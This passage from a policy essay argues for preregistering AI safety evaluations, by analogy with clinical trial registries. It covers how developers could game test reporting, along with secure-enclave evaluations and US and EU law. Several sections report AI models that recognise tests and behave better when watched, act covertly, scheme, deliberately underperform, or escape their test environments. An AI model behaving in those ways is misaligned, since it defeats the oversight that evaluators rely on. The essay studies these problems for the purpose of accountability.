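| Run but not reported | Only if the developer registered the test | Complete run logs, to reveal unregistered tests |
| Reported in a weaker form | Yes, if the entry is specific | The exact version, elicitation and scoring |
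| Run on several variants, with only the best shown | Not by itself | One entry per model that lists every variant, and complete run logs |
| Judged by a criterion chosen afterwards | Yes, if the rule is precise | A custodian, if the rule is secret |
| Whole report missing or late | Yes, if the developer registered | A deadline for reporting |

A run log would automatically record every test that staff run on a model, with the date, model version and settings. When a registered test has no result, as with OpenAI's missing loss-of-control tiers, the log would show whether the developer skipped the test or hid the score. The developer could include in each record a hash of the one before it and regularly send the latest hash to a custodian. If it later deleted or changed an old record, the hashes would no longer match. The log would still miss any test that staff ran on a system it didn't cover.

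The registry's most serious weakness is that it has no record of tests the developer ran but never registered, so logs matter most for those tests. A developer that expects a bad result can leave the test off its list, just as it can now leave it out of its model report. The registry would then help only if critics noticed that an obvious test was missing and complained before the model's release.

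Registration would make it easier to catch a developer that switches to a weaker version of a test. If OpenAI had registered which version of the virology test it would use for o3, it would have been committed to that version, but it could still have chosen the easier one at the start. Under the checklist in *Evaluation Cards*, the creators of a test would state beforehand how they will select and exclude tasks, which partly addresses this problem. Vaccaro suggests that researchers who plan to try several settings should register the whole range and report every result.

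Meta's 27 private variants of Llama 4 show why it matters whether a registry entry covers a whole model or a single variant. If a developer could register each variant separately under a code name, it could abandon 26 entries and publish the last. Readers would see the entries without results but could not connect them to the released model. With one entry per model, the developer would have to list every variant it considered for release. A custodian with the run logs could check the list. For tests on an outside website such as Chatbot Arena, the site's operators already have the records needed for that check.

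A registry entry could have supplied the dated rule that was missing in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, but a vague rule would not help. If OpenAI registered only its plan to make a "holistic judgment", almost any decision would be consistent with that plan.

A registry would be useful when a developer tests a model and then abandons it or uses it only internally, since outsiders might not otherwise learn that the model existed. It adds the least when a developer releases a model without any safety report, because that omission is already visible.

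### Registering after the fact

The most obvious way to cheat is to run a test, look at the score and then register the plan. *Big little lies*, a catalogue of ways to manipulate statistical results, notes that researchers sometimes write their preregistrations after the fact. *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis*, a critique of the badges that journals give to preregistered papers, argues that this is inevitable once registration becomes a goal in itself, and that the fraud will be easy to hide.

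Running an evaluation before registering it would be easier to conceal in AI than in medicine. A drug company can't secretly treat 500 patients before it registers a trial, because the hospitals, doctors and patients would know, but an AI developer can run a benchmark on its own computers in an afternoon.

To discourage this, Vaccaro's template has researchers disclose how many prompts and models they have already tried and confirm that they have not started collecting data. A dishonest developer could still lie on the form, but it would have to make a specific false statement that an employee or a leaked log could later disprove.

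Carro and colleagues recommend that outside reviewers make changes to the plan, which would make it harder for a developer to run a test privately and then submit that score. If a reviewer replaced 30 of the 100 virology questions, for example, the developer would have to run the test again. The private run would still help the developer predict the new score, because a model that scored 70% on the original questions would probably score close to that on the revised set. A developer that disliked its private score could also drop the test before any reviewer saw the plan.

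A developer that registers an evaluation before training ends knows less about how the finished model will score. But developers also test partly trained versions, and those scores may predict the final ones well. Carro and colleagues suggest that an organisation specify beforehand which tests it will use to check progress during development and which it will save for the finished model. The run log would then show whether staff had used any of the saved tests early.

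A developer can also cheat after it registers. Yamada's *How to Crack Pre-registration* (2018) describes "infinite re-experimenting", in which researchers keep repeating a registered experiment until they get the result they want. A model with a 10% chance of scoring below its alarm level on any one run has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of doing so at least once in ten independent runs. To prevent this, the developer would have to register the number of runs and report all of them, and someone would have to check the log.

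The surest way to stop a developer from running a test before it registers its plan is for an outside body to withhold the questions until then. The developer could still write similar questions and get a fair idea of how its model would do. If the body wants to use its questions again, they must also stay secret afterwards, so the AI Security Institute wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests.

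## Where does the comparison with drug trials fail?

Even if an outside body withheld the questions until the developer had registered its plan, the developer could follow that plan exactly, report every score and still give the public false reassurance. AI evaluations differ from drug trials in seven ways that affect how much registration can achieve. Better design can largely deal with four of them, but three limit what any registration scheme can show:

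| How AI evaluations differ | Best reply | Does the difference limit every scheme? |
|---|---|---|
| Few outsiders witness them | Observers, run logs and repeat tests | No |
| The model keeps changing | Register the exact version and the changes that require a retest | No |
| Much of the testing is exploratory | Register the dangers, the effort and the decision rule | Only for unplanned findings |
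| Publishing a plan may spoil the test or help an attacker | Publish part of the plan and show the rest to a third party | No |
| The developer gains from finding nothing | Try the method on a model known to have the ability | Yes, because testers can't be sure they drew out everything |
| The model may recognise the test | Compare its behaviour in artificial and realistic settings | Yes, because no test fully reproduces ordinary use |
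| The model has no single intended use | Name a primary outcome for each danger | Yes, because the list of dangers may be incomplete |

### When finding nothing is good news

Carelessness usually hurts a drug company that wants to show its drug works. If staff hand out the wrong pills or lose track of patients, they make the difference between the groups harder to detect, and the trial may fail. But a developer testing an AI model for a dangerous ability hopes for a low score, and carelessness makes one more likely. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that developers' safety plans assume, without saying so, that a model is safe to release if testers can't get it to do well on the test tasks.

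Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards if its model scores 50% or more on a virology test of 100 questions. The model would score 55% with full elicitation, including web search, carefully tuned prompts and several attempts per question. But the developer registers a plan to use a plain prompt, no tools and one attempt per question. It follows this plan exactly, publishes the resulting score of 40% and releases the model without the safeguards.

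None of medicine's usual checks would catch this. The plan came before the result, the measure did not change and nothing is missing from the report. Reporting a margin of error wouldn't help either. For 40 correct answers out of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 50%. With 1,000 questions and the same score, the interval would shrink to about 37% to 43%, and the wrong conclusion would look more certain.

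Registration does give experts a chance to object to a weak method before the test, if the entry describes it. But they could only argue that a better method might raise the score, because nobody would know about the 55% yet.

Medicine has a similar problem with non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. Schumi and Wittes (2011) write in *Through the looking glass* that such trials "tend to reward the careless". Investigators often use this design when giving patients a placebo would be unethical. They choose a margin, the largest loss of benefit they will accept, and the new drug passes if the trial rules out a bigger loss.

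A trial's randomisation could be so badly flawed that half the patients in each group get the new drug and half get the old one. If the old drug cures 60% of patients and the new one 40%, about 50% of each group will recover, and the trial will seem to show that the drugs are equally good.

Ordinary lapses can have a milder version of this effect. Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020) warn in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* that patients who don't follow their assigned treatment often make it easier to claim non-inferiority. Suppose the old drug cures 70% of patients, the new one 60% and no treatment 30%. If 40% of the patients in each group skip their pills, the cure rates fall to 54% and 48%, and the gap shrinks from ten points to six. With a margin of eight points, a large enough trial would pass the new drug, which should have failed.

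Regulators' first defence is to use earlier trials to fix the margin in advance. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) gives the example of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Past trials suggested that the older drug streptokinase reduced deaths by at least 2.1 percentage points. The FDA decided that reteplase could lose no more than half of this benefit, so its trial had to rule out an increase in deaths of 1.05 percentage points.

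The FDA also asks whether the trial could have detected a difference if one existed, a property called assay sensitivity. Since 1985 its regulations have said that a report claiming two drugs are similar should assess this. The FDA notes, for example, that even well-run trials in depression often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo, so if two antidepressants look equally good in a trial, perhaps neither worked in that trial.

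Weak elicitation has a closer equivalent in drug trials that look for side effects, where investigators may miss harms if they don't ask about them properly. *How experiences become data* found that patients in two trials of malaria and HIV drugs reported more when staff read them a checklist than when staff asked a general question. In-depth interviews uncovered still more. The extra answers did not change which events staff blamed on the drugs, but they might matter when researchers pool data from many patients.

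Medicine has no standard way of asking trial participants about harms, so AI developers can't simply copy a good rule from it. In *Evaluating harm associated with anti-malarial drugs*, a survey of researchers, 7 of 39 interventional studies relied on general questions alone. *Measurement of Adverse Events in Studies of Digital Health Interventions for Psychosis* found only four UK trial procedures with even basic instructions for asking about harms.

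AI evaluators can still borrow the idea of assay sensitivity, however. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) of APIsec Research Labs recommends a positive control: running the same test on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Suppose the reference model scores 56% with full elicitation but only 41% with the developer's registered method. Readers would then know that the method can understate a score by about 15 points, so a score of 40% should not reassure them. Kaur says that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them.

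Kaur also shows how to calculate how much a failed search should lower the odds that a model is dangerous. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds with probability *q*₁ against a dangerous model and *q*₀ against an acceptable one. If *n* independent campaigns all fail, the odds that the model is dangerous are multiplied by [(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]^*n*. With *q*₁ at 90% and *q*₀ at 10%, one failed campaign divides the odds by nine. If *q*₀ is 85%, the same failure reduces them only to two-thirds of their earlier value, because the campaign succeeds almost as often against an acceptable model. A high success rate against the reference model is therefore not enough to make a failed campaign strong evidence that a model is acceptable.

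Even a good positive control doesn't prove that elicitation was adequate for a new model, which may respond to different methods. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could reasonably justify their elicitation when the danger is misuse by people. Testers can have advantages the public lacks, such as the right to retrain the model or use a version without safety training. If the danger is that the model acts on its own, testers need to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to show that they have. A registry that records a developer's elicitation effort still can't show what a better attempt would have found.

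### Tests without witnesses

A drug trial involves patients, hospitals and ethics committees, whereas a few employees can run most AI evaluations privately and repeat them if they dislike the scores. Uplift studies are an exception, because they need human participants.

In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz discusses a more serious consequence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but argues that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

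Outside evaluators could serve as witnesses, but they often get little time and limited access to the model and to information, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

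Hardware might eventually help verify test records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that could prove that a test ran on the model in question, without revealing the model's details. Combined with checks on training, they could also prove that a developer ran particular automated tests at regular intervals. This would make run logs much harder to fake, but only on computers fitted with the devices.

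The speed of AI evaluations also makes them easier to check. FDA statisticians can reanalyse the data from a three-year trial, but they can't run it again. An outsider with access to the model could repeat a registered benchmark in a day, and wouldn't need to repeat every benchmark. If a developer had reported false scores on three of twelve tests, rerunning four at random would have about a 75% chance of including at least one of them. Small differences between runs could be due to chance, so both sides would have to agree beforehand how large a gap counts as a discrepancy.

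Repeat tests would still miss anything the developer never registered. But these are practical obstacles, and a developer willing to allow witnesses and keep complete logs could overcome most of them.

### A product that changes

A drug company sells the same active ingredient it tested, but an AI developer may train its model further between the test and the release, then keep updating it afterwards. Even if the model stays the same, the developer may connect it to new tools, or users may find better ways to prompt it. The test score then understates what people can do with the product.

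A drug's effects are not completely constant either, because patients and their other treatments change. Past trials showed that ACE inhibitors reduced deaths from heart failure. Doctors have since added other medicines to the standard treatment, and the FDA says it is not known whether ACE inhibitors still have the same effect alongside them. It therefore expects investigators who rely on old trials to show that conditions are still similar.

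Schumi and Wittes describe a related danger called "biocreep". Drug A beats a placebo, drug B proves not much worse than A, and drug C proves not much worse than B. After enough of these comparisons, the latest drug could be worse than a placebo.

The same thing could happen with updates to an AI model. Suppose a model scores 35% on the virology test, and the developer considers an update safe if it scores no more than four points above the previous version. After five updates, the model could score 55%, above the 50% threshold, even though every update had passed. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, but that comparison alone would have been a poor safeguard against this kind of gradual increase.

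A registry could require developers to compare every version with the same fixed threshold. The entry would identify the exact model tested, for example by a hash of its files, and list the changes that call for another test. These might include further training, a new tool or the removal of a safeguard. The entry could also set a date for retesting an unchanged model, since users' methods improve. Developers release updates often, so they would need to automate much of this work, but they could reuse their plans.

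### Testing without a script

Many of the most useful safety tests are exploratory. A red-teamer who gets an interesting answer follows it up, and may end up investigating a problem nobody had thought of. A fixed list of prompts would prevent this, and readers would learn almost nothing from a vague promise to "red-team the model".

Kaur identifies four things that a developer can still fix before it decides whether to release the model:

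| What to register | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Harm categories | Help with making nerve agents |
| Target detectable rate | A harmful answer to one request in 1,000 |
| Sampling strategy | Requests in five languages, written by ten chemists |
| Decision criteria | Delay the release if anyone gets a harmful answer and can reproduce it |

The detectable rate is especially useful because it lets readers work out, before the test, whether even a perfect result would mean much. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is dangerous, and who thinks releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay. Here "dangerous" means a particular rate of harmful answers, and "acceptable" means half that rate. The regulator would need this many test prompts, with no harmful answers at all:

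| Dangerous rate | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which could satisfy this regulator about fairly common failures but not rare ones. If a developer registered a 500-prompt test to rule out a one-in-10,000 failure, experts could object before the developer ran it.

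These figures hold only if the prompts are independent, but many suites contain variations on a few templates. If a suite of 520 prompts has ten versions of each request, and the answers within each set of ten have a correlation of 0.1, it provides only about as much information as 274 independent prompts. The problem is greater in red-teaming, where an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last answer, has made only one attempt. Replicating the result independently would mean repeating the whole campaign, for instance with a different expert.

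Kaur illustrates the confusion with Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. For four of 328 harmful prompts, the model gave a response judged worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not say how many were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts that led to a harmful response but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience. A developer registering a plan would have to specify whether it would count prompts or responses.

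Planning a test in advance matters less when exploration finds something. If a red-teamer gets a model to produce a dangerous answer and others can reproduce it, the model can produce that answer, whether or not anyone planned the attempt. The credibility of a claim to have found nothing depends much more on how hard people looked.

A developer may keep quiet about an unplanned discovery, which would not appear in any registry entry. The developer could promise in its plan to publish the number of serious findings from each testing campaign, but only the testers or someone with access to their records could check the figure.

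### Plans that spoil the test

Publishing a trial protocol does not change how the drug works, but an AI test may become worthless if its questions get into a model's training data, because the model can then repeat answers it has already seen. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong signs of such leaks in about half of 31 models. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) therefore argues that outside evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect.

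A detailed plan might also help someone who wants to build a weapon, by describing which steps are hardest and how a model could help with them. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* suggests dividing information about biological tests into three tiers:

| Tier | Who may see it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general method, models tested\*, sample tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, results on public benchmarks and limitations |
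| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers | Full descriptions of the threat\*, detailed methods, detailed analysis\* and an outline of how testers enhanced the model\* |
| 3 | Only those who need it, such as the model's developer or a government agency | Specific weaknesses in the model\*, training data and private test questions |

A registry could use the same division. The public part of an entry could give the number of tests, the general method, the alarm levels and the decision rule, while a trusted body kept the questions confidential. Outsiders could still count the missing results because they would know how many tests were registered.

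One weakness of the tiers as a guide to registration is that elicitation falls mainly under the enhancements in Tier 2, so the public might not learn whether a low score came from making little effort to elicit the model's capabilities. Many of the experts consulted wanted to make this information public, but they did not reach a consensus. The brief suggests that developers could at least publish general facts, such as the hours they spent, which would be enough to reveal a test done with very little effort.

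The asterisks mark information that may move to another tier depending on the results. The Frontier Model Forum has a sensible reason for this, since naming a model with an unrepaired weakness could help attackers. But the rule could also let a developer publish its reassuring results in full and say little about the alarming ones. To prevent this, the developer could register the exact conditions for withholding a result and tell the public whenever it used them. The brief reports that some experts want more openness from a developer that claims its model lacks a dangerous ability. That would be a good rule for registries too, because weak testing can miss a dangerous ability and make such a claim look true.

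Google DeepMind tried a technical solution to the secrecy problem in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test in which Google could not see the evaluators' prompts and the evaluators could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In medicine, "double-blind" usually means that neither the patients nor the investigators know who is getting which treatment. The evaluators in this pilot knew which model they were testing, so the design kept the prompts and weights secret but did not prevent the evaluators' expectations from biasing the results.

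The pilot ran in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory. In the general procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, each side first checks a signed record of the software in the enclave, then uploads its own material. The code runs only if both sides approve it, and they agree beforehand who will receive the results.

Two organisations used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, used reserved prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. A 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic and the UK institute had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class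 AI model*.

The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. They could not inspect all the code that ran the model, because Google would have had to rewrite too much of it using public software. Google's own services also signed and verified the record of what was in the enclave. Trask and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that AVERI accepted the limits on inspecting the code. Half of the report's 30 authors worked at Google, and the rest came from the other organisations involved.

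The pilot used a small model on a single processor, and the largest models would need many linked enclaves. The computing overhead is already under 5%, so the main obstacles are legal agreements and reviews of each side's code. If developers and evaluators can overcome these obstacles, evaluators could reuse secret questions on many models, and no developer could privately test its models on them first.

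An enclave could also provide trustworthy evidence of which software ran, but it would not force anyone to publish the score. It would work best alongside a registry that listed the test beforehand.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drug, an AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested, and there is growing evidence that this changes its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt et al., 2026) reviews findings from several developers. In one study, Anthropic looked inside a model for signs that it had recognised a test, and found them in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark but in under 1% of real conversations. Models mention that they might be in a test less often than these internal signs appear, so reading their answers is not a reliable way to detect this recognition.

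Models seem to behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. When OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, the model acted covertly more often. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could appear harmless in a test and behave differently after release.

Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example of how a model could meet a safety threshold in testing but exceed it in ordinary use. Suppose a model schemes against its users in 5% of test runs, and the developer has set a limit of 10%. If other evidence suggests that scheming is 20 percentage points more common in ordinary use, the rate there would be 25%. The developer might have registered the threshold, followed its plan and reported the result honestly, but the model would still be over the limit.

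A developer could register two versions of each task, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and report how the model's behaviour differs between them. More runs of the same test would not reveal this difference. The developer could also plan to report how often the model showed signs of recognising each version as a test. Both versions would need to be scored by the same rules for the comparison to be fair.

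This remedy is limited because some tasks have no realistic version, and a capable model might recognise even a convincing imitation. Such recognition also weakens the positive control, because results from a reference model that tries its best reveal little about a new model that deliberately does badly. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have deeper access, including to the model's internal workings, which might show what can't be seen in its answers. That would conflict with an arrangement like Google's pilot, in which the evaluators could not see the weights.

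If a model performs a dangerous task during a test, it is able to do so under those conditions, even if it detected the test. A low rate of bad behaviour is much less informative, because a model that detects a test may behave better than usual. A registry should therefore prevent developers from presenting a low rate in a test as the rate in ordinary use, although it can't supply the latter.

### No single intended use

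The purpose of a drug suggests the primary outcome for its trial. Investigators testing a drug for high blood pressure can recruit patients who have the condition and measure whether their blood pressure falls. A general-purpose AI model may be used for tasks as different as writing software and answering medical questions, so it has no obvious primary outcome. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, conclude that many existing evaluation practices are unsuitable for AI agents that pursue open-ended goals over long periods.

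It is also hard to find a representative sample of what people will ask. Kaur compared prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real requests from users. On two measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. The benchmarks may still be good tests, since attackers' requests also differ from ordinary ones, but no large public collection of real attacks exists for comparison.

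The best reply is to choose a primary outcome for each danger instead of one for the whole model. Developers can base these outcomes on their own risk thresholds. For example, a developer that has promised safeguards for a model that gives beginners substantial help with biological weapons can register one main measure of that help. It can do the same for cyberattacks and every other danger in its policy.

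A drug company that tests many primary outcomes has more chances to claim a false success, whereas an AI developer that must pass every safety test has more chances of a false alarm. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of failing each of twelve independent tests, it has a 46% chance of failing at least one. A developer could reasonably want a more forgiving rule, such as requiring extra safeguards only after three failures, which would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 2%.

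But the more forgiving rule would also pass a model that was extremely dangerous in virology and harmless in everything else. Registration can't determine how to balance these errors, but it can make the developer choose a rule before knowing which one its model would pass. It can also give critics time to argue that virology should have its own rule.

A developer can also register tests only for dangers that someone has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to require developers to publish, where safe, their reasons for believing they have covered all the relevant threats, and to have outside experts review those reasons. They think covering all the threats might be achievable for misuse, if the experts can anticipate what a malicious person would try. It is much harder for a model that acts on its own, because it may find ways to cause harm that no human has considered.

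## Who could make AI developers register and report their tests?

Even a well-designed registry would be of little use if developers could ignore it. Drug companies registered their trials because the leading journals would not publish unregistered ones and the FDA would not approve a drug until it had seen the company's trials. The later duty to post results has worked less well because it relies on fines that the FDA has apparently never imposed.

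Journals have no such hold over AI developers, so someone else would have to withhold something that developers need.

### What developers need

Developers can hardly do without permission to operate, and New York has already made that permission conditional on disclosure. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new state office. A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would impose a similar condition nationwide. But the statements required by both cover only the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company could file one and stay on the market while keeping all its test plans secret.

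A developer might leave one small market to avoid a rule, but it is less likely to do so when several states act together, as the journals did in 2004. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois, which all have laws on frontier AI, account for roughly 40% of the US AI market.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed enforcing registration through a developer's customers. Businesses that used a frontier model would have to check that it was on a national registry, so an unregistered model would lose its buyers. The government could also fine the developer a percentage of its annual turnover.

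Governments also buy AI, and can set conditions on their purchases without imposing a duty on the whole industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that public buyers require independent audits, especially for AI used in health and defence. Buyers could require a registry number in the same way. This would not affect developers that don't sell to governments, and an agency that badly wanted a particular model might waive the rule.

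Insurers could demand test records before covering a developer. Some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on these requests quickly, and to require the frontier AI companies they buy from to have explicit cover for such risks. An insurer that offered this cover could ask for every registered plan and its result. But insurers mainly care about the losses they would have to pay, so if a policy pays out at most $100 million, the insurer has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion.

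Evaluators can put little pressure on developers that can release models without their endorsement. METR could refuse to review a model report unless the developer had registered its tests, but the developer could then choose a less demanding evaluator or none at all. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from choosing auditors likely to favour them. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate, audit or insure AI, which could gain business from its recommendations.

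Evaluators would have much more influence if the law required developers to hire one. In July 2026, Illinois's governor signed the first US state law requiring annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits will not begin until 2028.

### What the laws require

The American rules mainly require a large developer to publish a framework, which sets out how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. New York's law counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. None of the laws and bills below requires a developer to register individual tests in advance:

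| Rule | Plan before testing? | List of all tests run? | Publication of results? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | No test-by-test plan | No | A summary, in some cases | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | General framework only | No | Summaries | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | General framework only | No | Summaries | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
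| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | General framework only | Partly: each assessment made under the framework | Yes, with redactions | $1 million per violation per day |

California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, by the time they release a model. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), covers only assessments that developers carry out under their own frameworks, and one assessment may include many tests. A developer that ran four biology tests might therefore summarise them as one reassuring assessment without mentioning that one of the tests reached its alarm level.

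That summary could break another part of the law, which bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general, who enforces the law, would also have to learn that the omitted test existed. SB 53 protects employees who report violations, which may be the most likely way for a hidden test to be discovered. If the law required registration, an employee who knew of an unregistered test could report the missing registration alone as a violation.

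The framework is the closest thing to a plan, because it must describe the developer's risk thresholds. But the developer can change it, and has 30 days to publish and justify a material change. Suppose a developer sees a worrying score on 1 September, raises its threshold the next day and releases the model on 15 September. The law appears to let it wait until 2 October to announce the change. Readers would learn of the change too late to help them decide whether to use the model at launch.

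An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made developers describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed both requirements, as the amendments in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. New York's legislators also dropped an audit requirement from their RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

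New York's law still offers the most direct route to a registry. It lets the new office decide what information the disclosure statement must contain, and consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The office could arguably use these powers to make developers register their evaluations without a new law. A developer might challenge this in court, because the items the act lists for the statement cover only the company's identity, ownership and contacts.

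The state laws can also make a voluntary promise binding. New York's attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its own framework, so a developer whose framework promised to register every dangerous-capability test could be penalized for skipping one. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois audits will also check companies against their own published standards. Being held to their promises gives developers a reason to promise less, or to qualify what they promise, as OpenAI did with "where appropriate and practicable".

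### Stronger powers in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them. The safety chapter of its Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Signing the code is optional, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers who don't sign must show compliance by other means.

According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer that signs the code gives the EU's AI Office a report before putting a model on the market. The report explains how the developer identified, analysed and reduced serious risks. The public gets a summary only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce those risks. The code also requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. A developer therefore has to document its methods well, but it can do so after seeing the results.

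Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request information, gain access to models and order recalls. It could probably ask a developer to list every test it had run on a particular model. That would be the closest existing equivalent to the FDA's demand for all relevant trials. But the Commission would have to ask for the list, and the public might never see it.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

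Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The act comes closest to requiring a complete list of tests, because a developer releasing a model would have to report each catastrophic-risk assessment it made under its framework, along with the results.

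The bill also forbids developers from knowingly giving a false impression in these reports. A developer that described nine tests with reassuring results and hid three with alarming results might break this rule even if every sentence in the report were true.

A drafting problem could weaken the duty to report each assessment. The bill defines an "assessment" as a review by a licensed outside organisation, but the reporting clause seems to refer to the developer's own assessments. If Congress doesn't clarify this, developers could dispute what they have to report, as drug sponsors did for a decade under the 2007 law.

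Large developers would also have to hire an auditor each year and publish a redacted version of the report. The auditor would see unredacted records and have to describe any material departure from the framework and the reasons for it. If the framework listed the planned tests, the auditor could do what Goldacre's team did with trial protocols, but with access to the company's files. In the bill's current form, though, a developer could satisfy the auditor with a framework that named no tests.

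The bill would require an advance plan only from the outside organisations that would verify the safety of the very largest developers. To get a licence, these organisations would have to tell the Commerce Department which benchmarks, metrics and methods they proposed to use. They could lose the licence if they departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired their work. Developers would not have to submit a plan, although they have more reason to switch tests.

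The bill's effect on state law might outweigh these gains. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in areas including transparency about catastrophic risk. New York's office would then probably lose its chance to require registration.

The bill's maximum fines are much larger than New York's. A developer that published a required report 60 days late could be fined up to $60 million under the bill, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. For the smallest developer that New York counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. In the EU, a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. But even very large fines have little effect if nobody imposes them, as experience with US trial law has shown.

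### Guidance from the testing institutes

In July 2026 NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that test AI, published guidance that could help lawmakers write a registration rule. The network includes members from the United States, Britain, the European Union and Japan. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that software can grade.

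NAAIMES describes preregistration as best practice but mentions it only in the glossary. Its definition closely matches what Britain's AI Security Institute already does before it sets up a model. The definition doesn't require evaluators to publish their plan, have it time-stamped or give anyone else a copy.

The main text recommends some of the same habits without using the word. Evaluators should decide what they want to measure before they run anything. They should adjust their prompts on one set of questions and keep another set, typically 20% to 30% of the total, for the final score. They should also record which settings they tried and discarded, and label each run as debugging, development or final.

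An auditor could use these labels to tell a practice run from the real test and to ask why a "final" run had no published score. However, the guidance is voluntary and does not cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out red-teaming, uplift studies, most testing of AI agents and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, which together include many of the most important safety tests.

NAAIMES could still influence developers through existing laws. California and New York require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate international standards and industry best practices. If the network turned its glossary entry into a full recommendation and extended it to developers, those companies would find it harder to explain why they didn't preregister their tests.

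### Who should keep the registry?

The registry's custodian would need to receive plans before testing, protect the secret parts and notice when results were missing. Four kinds of organisation could do some of this:

| Custodian | What it could see | What it could enforce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator, such as New York's new office | Whatever the law makes developers file | Fines, and in some places access to the market | It may lack expertise or leave its powers unused |
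| A government testing institute, such as Britain's | Plans that developers share, and its own results | Very little without a new law | Developers can decline to cooperate |
| A body of independent evaluators | Internal records and run logs, if developers grant access | Loss of its endorsement | It may depend on developers for access or money |
| A public archive, such as the Open Science Framework | Only the entries that developers submit | Time stamps and automatic publication dates | It can't investigate or punish anyone |

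McKernon and colleagues wanted national governments to run the registry and keep its contents largely confidential. Developers would describe each model's size, training and security, and report the results of any evaluations they had run. Governments would know far more about AI development, but outsiders could not count missing results as DeVito and colleagues did with clinical trials.

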